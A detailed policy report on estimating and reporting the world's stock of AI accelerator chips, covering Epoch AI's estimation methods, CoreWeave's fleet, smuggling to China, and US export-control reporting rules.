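At the growth rate of recent years, doubling the assumed life from four to eight years raises the total by less than 4%. The three-month installation lag changes the total by about five times as much. If purchases level off, doubling the assumed life doubles the total.

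The number of chips in a fleet can level off while its computing power is still growing. Google received roughly 2 million TPUs a year in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it continued at that rate, its fleet would level off at 8 million TPUs if each chip lasted four years, 12 million if each lasted six and 16 million if each lasted eight. Some analysts expect Google to receive more than 4 million in 2026, so its fleet has not levelled off yet.

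A boom in purchases leads to a boom in retirements some years later. Chips from 2025 would leave service in 2029, 2031 or 2033, depending on whether they are assumed to last four, six or eight years. A total that ignores retirement can therefore be nearly right for years and then quickly become much too high.

### Reconstructing CoreWeave's fleet

Epoch AI has tried to estimate CoreWeave's GPU fleet from outside the company. When CoreWeave prepared to go public in early 2025, it disclosed how many GPUs it had, and how much power capacity supported them, at the end of each of the previous three years. At the end of 2024 it had 250,000 GPUs, mostly Hopper models (the H100's generation), in 32 data centers, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1*. For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only the power capacity.

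| End of year | GPUs | Power (MW) | Watts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 | 588 |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 | 1,321 |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 | 1,440 |
| 2025 | about 497,000 (estimate) | 850 | about 1,710 |

Epoch AI interprets these figures as IT power, the electricity that servers and other computing equipment use, excluding cooling and other building loads. The low wattage in 2022 suggests a mix of older and smaller chips.

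For 2023, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its old fleet, which would have freed about 5 megawatts. New chips would then have taken up 65 megawatts, enough for about 44,200 H100s. The stock equation then gives 17,000 + 44,200 − 8,500 = 52,700, close to the 53,000 that CoreWeave disclosed. If CoreWeave had retired nothing, it would have added only 36,000 GPUs, at 1,667 watts each. That is more than an H100 and its share of the server seem to need, so it is reasonable to assume some retirement.

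In 2024, CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of power, or 1,472 watts per GPU if it retired none. The H100 itself accounts for 700 watts, about 48% of this, and other computing equipment accounts for the rest. Epoch AI also estimated power per GPU from H100 server specifications and got 1,454 watts.

The estimate for 2025 needs more assumptions. CoreWeave's capacity at the end of each quarter was 420, 470, 590 and 850 megawatts. To convert the 490 megawatts added during the year into chips, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's customers outside China in general. It allows 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300. It also assumes that the lag between Nvidia booking a sale and the chips going into operation was one quarter in the first half of the year, 0.8 quarters in the third quarter and 0.4 in the fourth. It justifies the shorter lags partly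 by arguing that no company would want billions of dollars of chips sitting idle. But CoreWeave had $6.9 billion of infrastructure out of service at the end of September, so something close to that seems to have happened.

The estimate is about 247,000 new GPUs, with a 90% confidence interval of 237,000 to 258,000. This brings the running fleet to about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that such a fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rents, close to CoreWeave's revenue of $5.1 billion. A second estimate of the fleet, based on the ratio of computing power to electricity at a data center in Abilene, Texas, is 734,000 H100-equivalents, 6% lower. These checks are encouraging, but the confidence interval looks too narrow because it includes error in Nvidia's sales, the lag and the watts per GPU, but not the possibility that CoreWeave bought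 a different mix of GPUs from everyone else.

Power figures also cannot show when chips are replaced. If CoreWeave replaced 10,000 H100s with B300s, it could run about 6,500 B300s on the same electricity. Its fleet would have about 3,500 fewer chips but about 4,800 more H100-equivalents, and its reported megawatts would not change.

CoreWeave also owned chips that were waiting for power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected the company to add 145 to 200 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, and assumed that it already had the chips for the first five weeks, or about 40% of that capacity. Epoch AI puts this inventory at 79,000 GPUs and CoreWeave's whole stock at about 520,000, but adding the inventory to the 497,000 powered GPUs gives 576,000. The smaller total looks more plausible, because 40% of the expected capacity would power roughly 26,000 to 38,000 GPUs, and 79,000 is about enough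 for the entire quarter. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's total is 852,000, and a count of powered chips alone would have missed about 8% of it.

CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September and expected over 1.85 gigawatts by the end of the year. If B300s used all of the 850 megawatts added in the first nine months of the year, they would number about 376,000. But the company has also begun to run Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation, so converting power to a chip count now requires a second wattage and a new guess at the mix of chips.

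### Net and gross reports

CoreWeave's GPU count rose by a net 36,000 in 2023. If Epoch AI is right about retirement, the company added about 44,500 chips and removed 8,500. An authority could ask owners to report either the net change or the gross additions and removals.

A net report is shorter and reveals less about a company's business, but it can hide large receipts and disposals. Suppose an owner reports 100,000 chips in January and 100,000 in December. Its stock may not have changed at all, or it may have received 40,000 chips and disposed of 40,000. In the second case, the authority would want to know whether the chips disposed of went to a scrap dealer, a neocloud or a buyer in a restricted country. A gross report would list the receipts and disposals and name the other party to each, so the authority could compare the entries with that party's records.

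Net totals in H100-equivalents can hide even more. An owner could sell 40,000 H100s, buy about 17,600 B300s and report no change. The H100s sold would total more than 50 times the 12-million-TPP limit in the BIS rule.

Gross reports, which count receipts and disposals separately, need separate categories for warranty swaps and internal moves. A warranty swap adds one receipt and one disposal even though the owner's total stays the same, and so does moving a chip between two of an owner's sites if each site reports separately. Without these categories, a large owner's routine repairs and moves could look like frequent buying and selling.

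## Estimating holdings from public evidence

Most owners of AI chips don't have to report them to anyone, so outsiders infer the public figures from company accounts, price reports and satellite images. Epoch AI publishes the fullest set of these estimates in three linked datasets. *AI Chip Sales* covers how many chips the designers have sold. *AI Chip Owners* divides those chips among companies, so any error in the sales data carries over into the ownership data. *AI Chip Users* covers the capacity available to five AI developers, much of it rented.

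### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but seldom says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI therefore starts with the "compute" line in Nvidia's accounts, which leaves out networking equipment and came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. It deducts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and then calculates

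chips sold = revenue from a model ÷ average price of that model

Price is the hardest input to estimate. Reports in 2024 put the H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000, and some did not distinguish the price of a bare chip from a server's price per chip. Epoch AI estimated $25,000 to $32,000 for the H100 that year, and about $38,000 to $49,000 for the newer B300. If Nvidia earned $30 billion from B300s in one quarter at those prices, it would have sold between 610,000 and 790,000 of them.

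In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell shortfall equals about 1 million H100e, more than xAI owned at the time. The Hopper estimate was closer, but the match is weaker evidence for the model because Epoch AI sensibly used Nvidia's figure, a rare piece of hard data, to help set its price assumptions, so the figure can't also be used to test them. When Epoch AI fixed a bug in its code in January 2026, the corrected model gave more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been.

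Google's TPUs need a different calculation. Google buys them from Broadcom, which handles their production, and Epoch AI estimates how much Google pays in total. It estimates the price of each chip from the cost of making it:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Epoch AI puts the margin at 50% to 65%, so the price could be 2 to 2.9 times the cost. The margin alone can therefore change the estimated number of TPUs by more than 40%. The mix of TPU models matters even more for estimates of computing power. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions, mainly to reflect a faster switch to newer TPUs. The revision raised its estimate of the number of chips by about 5% and its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

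Amazon also designs chips for its own data centers. Until March 2026, Epoch AI inferred the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from one large deployment, Project Rainier, and arrived at about 2.5 million. It then switched to volumes that Amazon had disclosed, and the estimate fell to about 1.4 million. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates of shipments.

### From chips to owners

Nvidia discloses roughly how much of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, but not each customer's share. Epoch AI gets the shares from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then adjusts them to fit Nvidia's statements.

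| Company | Share of Nvidia's total revenue (Bloomberg, through January 2025) | Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | about 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | 7–8% |

The last column is higher partly because it leaves out Nvidia's sales of gaming chips and other products that these companies hardly buy. The analysts' figures are rough. Omdia estimates that Meta bought 224,000 chips in 2024, but Meta said in January that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. Meta never confirmed whether it did.

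Capital spending provides a partial check. Meta and Microsoft get most of their AI chips from Nvidia, so Epoch AI compared each company's estimated payments to Nvidia with its total spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia's part of Meta's budget would have shrunk in 2025, during a building boom. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the share to about 13%. But a second calculation, starting from the capital budgets, gave about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The check can reveal a gross error but is too imprecise to resolve a difference of three percentage points, or roughly 200,000 H100e over the first three quarters of 2025. It works less well for Google, which also spends heavily on TPU data centers, and for Amazon, which also builds warehouses.

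A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, then

share of chips = share of revenue × (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is about 50% and the discount is 5% to 10%, a hyperscaler gets 1.03 to 1.06 times as many chips as its share of revenue suggests. In the $30 billion example, a middle price of $43,000 per chip gives about 700,000 B300s. Microsoft's 21% share would be 147,000 chips, and correcting for the discount raises this to between 151,000 and 156,000, or roughly 350,000 H100e. This assumes Microsoft bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China.

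Epoch AI uses other methods for some owners. It estimates xAI's chips from the capacity of xAI's data centers, and CoreWeave's mainly from the power figures discussed above. It assigns all Trainium chips to Amazon, all Huawei chips to China and, through 2025, all TPUs to Google. The TPU rule is already becoming outdated because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom, and Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026.

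### From one figure to a range

Epoch AI combines these uncertainties with a Monte Carlo model, which draws a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. In the B300 example, one run might combine a price of $40,000 with a Microsoft share of 22%, which gives 165,000 chips before the discount correction. Another might combine $47,000 with 19% and give 121,000. The median of the runs is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% confidence interval.

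An estimate's interval can only reflect sources of error that the researchers considered. Epoch AI's usual margin, a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, would have given the old Trainium2 estimate an interval of 1.7 to 3.8 million chips, but the revised figure is 1.4 million, which is below that range.

Overlapping ranges can make the order of two companies look less certain than it is. Microsoft's and Meta's ranges may overlap even though Microsoft almost certainly has more Nvidia chips, because part of each range comes from uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. Epoch AI points out that if the sales estimate is too high, both companies have fewer chips than estimated, and their order stays the same.

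### The latest totals

Epoch AI put the world total at over 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In May, Josh You (2026) put it at around 20 million in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. His figure matches the data for the end of 2025, so the total is certainly higher now. The total grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to a Russian report on Epoch AI's data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). At that rate, 20 million at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 32 million by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter.

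The growth rate depends heavily on the unit. The world's inference capacity grew 4.6-fold over the same year on Epoch AI's newer index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of this capacity but only half of the peak arithmetic speed. The index is theoretical, and in a test with one model, Kimi K3, a Blackwell system produced about half of the predicted output.

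The newest ownership shares are still those for the end of 2025, when the five hyperscalers held 71%. Google was the largest owner, with around 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world's computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of these (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

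Epoch AI can't name the owners of about a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chips provide two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so this is roughly a sixth of the total. Dozens of neoclouds may own most of it. Some belongs to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the US promote and companies usually own. Sovereign AI brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025.

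Estimates for AI developers are more precise when there is more public evidence. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's AI division had 551,000 to 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025. This range is narrow because the company does most of its computing at a few very large sites. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how much of its fleet DeepMind uses.

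### Chips smuggled to China

The world total already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded their sale to someone. It is difficult to work out how many ended up in China. The range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined comes from two calculations in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

One calculation starts with 12 alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, drawn from indictments and press investigations. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other case involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

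Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that 25% of smuggled chips are detected, so each known chip represents four. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so the 25% draws on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%, which means each known chip could represent anywhere from 10 chips to 1.25. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

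The other calculation multiplies the number of black-market dealers inside China by the chips each one sells. For 2024 it uses 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, and the upper end is 2.3 million. Much of the method comes from the think tank CNAS (2025), whose researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

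Epoch AI averages random draws from the two calculations, giving more weight to the first, and gets a median of 660,000. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the two calculations have independent errors. They share some cases and depend on much of the same journalism, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 H100e adds little independent support because it is also based on the CNAS figures. It is lower than Epoch AI's estimate mainly because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips were Blackwells.

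Customs records are better corroboration. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, which may explain why importers there declared shipments that exporters in Malaysia did not declare.

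ChinaTalk also estimated China's total computing power from demand. It assumed that the country's AI work needs about 558,000 H100e in operation and that 20% of the fleet is operating at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million H100e. This almost exactly matches its estimate from supply, but the match could easily be luck, because ChinaTalk's own range for the share in operation includes both 10% and 30%, which would give 5.6 million and 1.9 million.

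### Counting from above

The second way to estimate a total starts with individual data centers. Researchers find a site through company announcements, news reports or existing databases, then look at satellite images for cooling equipment, which usually stands on the roof or beside the building. The type of cooling and the number of units and fans indicate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power it can use. TechSpot reports that for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, Epoch AI also used land-use maps and gas turbine permits, and estimated about 691 megawatts.

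The researchers next subtract the power for cooling and other building systems, which adds 20% to 50% to what the computing equipment needs, and convert the remainder into a number of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts one Nebraska site at 237 megawatts of computing equipment and 199,000 H100e, or about 840 H100e per megawatt, from a mix of four TPU models. For 2028 it projects 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts, or almost 2,300 per megawatt. At that later rate, today's 237 megawatts would support about 540,000 H100e. An observer who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong generation of chip could therefore misjudge the computing power by a factor of more than two.

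Epoch AI launched its site database in November 2025 and had reached 44% coverage by the following September. It puts the combined capacity of 99 sites at 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The sites' average consumption is usually only 60% to 80% of capacity, so an accelerator count based on meter readings would be too low without a correction. The method also works in China, where Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest site in the world.

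### Where the two routes overlap

The two routes can be checked against each other where an owner has both an estimated share of sales and a visible site. Oracle is the best example. Its estimated 7% to 8% share of Nvidia's AI chip sales implies that it bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Its largest project, in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e installed by September, according to Epoch AI. That would be about half of Oracle's new chips, which is plausible, but a third or two-thirds would be plausible too, so the check rules out only large errors.

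The ownership figure for xAI comes from its sites, so there is no second estimate to compare it with. Amazon's disclosure showed that inferring its Trainium total from one deployment had produced an estimate almost 80% too high. A well-observed site shows the minimum number of chips an owner has, but the total also depends on sites nobody has examined.

The two routes also have opposite timing errors, because sales data include chips in transit or waiting for power and site data don't. Even the 44% coverage figure relies on a world total that has to come from sales data. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a more independent check further up the supply chain, which compares the memory, packaging and wafers implied by its chip counts with estimates of how much manufacturers supplied.

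### What outsiders depend on

Both routes depend on companies that can stop disclosing information at any time. Nvidia gave no customer breakdown for the quarter that ended in October 2025. The next quarter it gave one for "hyperscalers", a group that includes Meta, whereas earlier breakdowns had covered large cloud providers, a group that excludes Meta. Each group made up about half of revenue, so a reader who missed the change of label would have missed a fall in the large cloud providers' share. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity in terms of power over several years.

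Much of the remaining evidence comes from analysts who sell their work. Epoch AI relies on the portion they make public, and the newest Bloomberg estimate it cites is from January 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis has its own satellite-based model of data centers but offers it only to paying clients, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI's method is public, but the federation notes that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to read the images. A government could buy better estimates than the public has, but these would still not be actual counts.

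The ownership data also assign chips to companies, not countries. In October 2026, Epoch AI added a separate dataset that estimates each country's computing power from customs records and Chinese production data, but customs records don't show who owns a chip after it arrives. Only the site database gives both an owner and an address, and it covers less than half of the total.

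## Who reports: sellers, owners, sites or the chips themselves

A government can require reports on AI chips by law, and what it learns will depend largely on the source. Sellers know what they shipped and to whom, but often not what happened to it later. Owners know what they still have. Site operators know how much power their buildings draw, and a chip with the right software can supply evidence of where it is. American officials and lawmakers have used or considered all four sources, and the rules now in force rely mainly on sellers.

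### Sellers report transfers

The newest reporting duty took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of the BIS rule on remote access. Suppliers must file monthly reports under new section 743.10 of the export regulations if they want to ship advanced chips without a licence to companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the United States. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

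The duty falls on the "exporter, reexporter, or transferor", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter sends chips out of the United States, a reexporter sends them from one foreign country to another, and a transferor passes them to a new user within the same country. A distributor in Singapore could therefore have to file, as well as an American server maker. National Law Review (2026) lists what each report must contain:

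- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock code (SKU) and detailed export-control classification
- its TPP and the quantity
- the date of the transaction

Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, which would have made the first ones due on 1 December.

Most of these fields are useful for counting chips. The product name, stock code and quantity give the number of chips of each model, which officials can convert into any unit. The names of ultimate parent companies let officials combine purchases by several subsidiaries of one company.

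The reports are much less useful for working out what a company has later. Suppose an American cloud company receives 20,000 chips at a site in Malaysia in December and 5,000 more in January. BIS can add the two reports and get 25,000. In March, the company moves 8,000 of the chips to its site in Japan and scraps 1,000. The move to Japan is a reexport, but Japan isn't one of the five countries, and scrapping a chip isn't a transfer. BIS would still have a total of 25,000 when the company has 16,000 of the chips left in Malaysia. The total would also leave out any chips that were in Malaysia before 19 November.

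Another weakness is that the list of fields omits serial numbers. If a server maker ships 10,000 chips to a distributor in Singapore, and the distributor passes them on to the cloud company a month later, BIS could receive two reports of 10,000 chips. Officials would have to work out from the names, dates and stock codes whether the reports covered one batch or two.

Recipients without an American parent need a licence instead, but a licence doesn't show that the chips were delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes BIS tables of licences for sales to China, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. The tables mark the approved transactions as "Approved,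 not shipped", and Nvidia reportedly said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences. Even at one H100-equivalent each, counting the approved chips would raise ChinaTalk's estimate of China's holdings from 2.8 million H100-equivalents by almost a third, though perhaps none of the chips have arrived.

The same tables show why the names of parent companies matter. Nvidia received approval to sell 75,000 chips to Beijing Bytedance Technology, and AMD received approval to sell 75,000 to Beijing Zitiao Network Technology, which ByteDance wholly owns. Tencent also appears twice, once as its subsidiary Oriental Power Holdings. A reader who didn't know how these companies were linked would count four buyers approved for 75,000 chips each, instead of two approved for 150,000 each.

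### A ratio that needs a running total

BIS issued those China licences partly under a rule that already depends on cumulative sales. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) made exports of chips such as the H200 eligible for case-by-case review. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse them. To qualify, an applicant must show that exports of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half the amount of that product that American customers have received for use in the United States.

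The rule's introduction describes this as a ratio of shipments, while the regulation compares aggregate TPP. The two measures give the same answer for a single unchanged product, because every unit has the same TPP, but they could differ if the manufacturer altered the product during its life. Applicants must explain any changes to the product's specifications and state how many units have gone to commercial customers in the United States.

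The American side of the ratio counts units shipped to American customers from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. If those customers have received 600,000 units, the limit for China is 300,000. An applicant that shows 250,000 earlier exports can export 50,000 more under that limit. Because the American total counts shipments rather than current holdings, it would stay at 600,000 even if American companies had since scrapped or resold 100,000 of the units.

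It is less clear who can supply the evidence. The wording seems to cover all sales of a product, regardless of the seller. If so, a server maker that applied for a licence would need sales figures from the chip's designer and from rival server makers. An independent laboratory must test the chips' performance before export, usually on a sample, but it doesn't audit the sales totals. BIS says it will routinely confirm applicants' certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

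### What sellers must find out about their customers

Sellers also have to collect information that they don't routinely file. The November rule limits capacity for Chinese and other restricted companies. Under that limit, a seller must learn enough about how a foreign data center checks its customers to show that the seller did not know of a forbidden use. If the data center declines to answer, the law presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that a seller must therefore know its customer's customers. The seller must also be able to give the evidence to BIS, which could request it in an investigation but does not receive a regular inventory.

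Data center operators will need their own totals because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer, even when the chips stay in the same rack. An operator that gradually rents more capacity to Chinese companies could therefore need a licence without buying or moving anything. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that operators must find a reliable way to measure the aggregate TPP they provide across all their customers. The rule is unclear about whether they must add separate restricted customers together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s from the same data center, each would have about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they would have 15.8 million, which is over it.

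This part of the rule may face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The agency supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such services but has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose all of the rule. The monthly reports on physical shipments have a firmer legal basis, since BIS has long regulated the movement of goods.

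### Reports from the foundry

Further up the supply chain, foundries have reported to BIS since 2025. For each "authorized" chip designer they serve, they must give the designer's name and address, the names of its advanced products and the number of chips they sold to it in the quarter. Reports are due within 30 days of each quarter's end, according to BIS's *Reporting requirements for "front-end fabricators"*. Foundries must also complete a form with questions about each customer, such as whether it has ordered more chips than a company of its size would need.

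A foundry's report can include chips that no seller has yet shipped to a user, including chips a cloud company designed for its own data centers. But foundries may leave out designers that have both "approved" and "authorized" status. If the largest designers have both, the reports omit most of the world's accelerators. That would make sense for BIS's purpose of finding suspicious customers, but a count has to include the largest designers.

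These duties concern exports or foundry sales, so they leave out most sales within the United States. When an American server maker sells a chip to an American cloud company for a data center in Virginia, the chip has not been exported, and the seller files nothing under section 743.10. Most of the world's new AI computing power is in the United States, so a complete count based on sellers' reports would need a domestic reporting duty, which none of the federal rules described here includes.

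### Owners report stocks

An owner's report counts the chips a company has on a given date. It can include chips bought years ago, bought second-hand or kept in storage, and leave out those the company has scrapped. Reports from the five hyperscalers alone would cover most of the world's AI computing power.

The United States has tried this once. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require any company that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The department drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information about industries important to national defense. In January 2024, the White House announced that the department had begun to require reports, apparently through a first mandatory survey, according to Mayer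 Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024).

In September 2024, BIS proposed to make the reports a regular duty. The process would have had several steps:

1. Each quarter, a company would notify BIS if it had acquired a cluster above the threshold or planned to do so within six months. Very large training runs would also have required a notification.
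2. BIS would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to respond to requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before its duty ended.

The notice of plans, which sales reports lack, would have let BIS learn of some clusters before the chips arrived and compare the plans with later reports. The final step would also have kept a company in the records for some time after it stopped buying.

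However, the proposal had large gaps as a count of chips. It defined a cluster by its network speed and peak arithmetic speed, with an arithmetic threshold equal to roughly 50,000 H100s at 8 bits. A company with 300,000 H100s split evenly among ten separate clusters would have had no cluster to report. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for clusters or training runs. Its sample question topics were mostly about AI models, including their safety tests and the protection of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). BIS could have asked for an inventory of chips, but the listed topics did not require one.

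The proposal also left unclear whether a developer that rented a whole site would have had to report the cluster there, because it applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. The rules covered companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches, as well as US citizens, permanent residents and any other individuals located in the United States. A subsidiary incorporated abroad might have fallen outside them. The fine for failing to report could not exceed $10,000, less than a third of the launch price of one H100, although the law also allowed up to a year in prison.

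Some commenters wanted BIS to go further. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) asked the agency in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* to add a chip registry that would track large collections of hardware. The proposed rule was still not final in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The department's authority came from the Defense Production Act, not the order, so a later administration could propose similar reports as long as Congress keeps the relevant parts of that law in force.

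### Limits on where a company could hold its chips

Five days before the revocation, BIS had published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have made companies track their own holdings by country. The rule sorted countries into tiers and limited how much computing power most of them could receive. A trusted company from an allied country could apply for "universal" status, which would have let it build data centers in many countries without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it could have placed no more than 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one country outside the top tier. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes this status and the country caps on chips.

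A company can't comply with a percentage limit unless it knows its total. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents worldwide could have held 140,000 in India, for example. If it had then retired 500,000 older H100-equivalents in the United States, its limit for India would have fallen to 105,000. A company already at the limit would have exceeded it by 35,000 without sending any more chips to India. Because the limit depended on retirements as well as purchases, officials could not have checked compliance from sales records alone.

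The rule also let a customer receive small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence. The White House put that limit at roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. Checking it would have required adding up every seller's shipments to the customer, since a customer could stay under the limit with each of five sellers and still exceed it in total.

BIS never applied these limits. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rescission removed the country tiers and the special authorisation for data centers but kept some other controls.

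A government that revived owner reports would still have trouble getting them from foreign companies. The United States can order an American company to report its chips in Malaysia, but it has much less power over a Malaysian company that owns chips there. It could make regular reports a condition of buying more American chips, much as section 743.10 makes reports a condition of avoiding a licence. This would work better with companies that expect to keep buying than with those that have all the chips they want or buy them from smugglers. The host country could also require reports, as Malaysia plans to do with a disclosure law.

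### Sites register

A register of data centers starts with their addresses. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute included such a registry in their 2025 study of how countries could verify an agreement on AI development. It would suit a treaty because a large data center is hard to hide and can't move, so an inspector can visit it, and a rival government can compare the list with satellite images. If an image shows a 200-megawatt site that is not on the list, that site can be investigated.

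Existing site reports mostly concern energy and the environment. A US bill from 2026 would require annual environmental reports from data centers above 50 megawatts. A 2024 European Union regulation sets a much lower threshold. Each year, operators with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their installed power, electricity use and water use, among other things, to a common database.

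Such reports would give people counting chips a list of places to look, but only a rough idea of what is inside. If the 50 megawatts in the US bill covers the whole building, about half would reach the chips, enough for roughly 25,000 accelerators at 1,000 watts each. But the same building could hold only ordinary servers, with no accelerators. The power figure also would not show a switch to faster chips.

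A register designed for counting would therefore need to record the number of chips of each model as well as the power. Google could report both for a site it owns and runs. A colocation operator often can't report the chips, but it could list its tenants and the power each has contracted for, and the authority could then ask the tenants for their inventories. If those inventories implied 30 megawatts at a building that used 60, the authority would know that a tenant or a large number of machines was missing from the reports.

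Small sites are the main weakness of a site register. A company could place 100,000 chips in one building, or 1,000 in each of 100 buildings. Spreading the chips out makes them worse for training a large model, but they can still serve users. A site register could miss all 100 buildings, while a report from the chips' owner would include them.

### Chips report their own location

In the remaining design, the hardware provides the report. A chip, or the server it sits in, exchanges signed messages with computers at known locations. A secret key inside the chip identifies which chip sent the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Several measurements can show that a chip sold to a buyer in Singapore is not in Beijing, if the method resists tampering.

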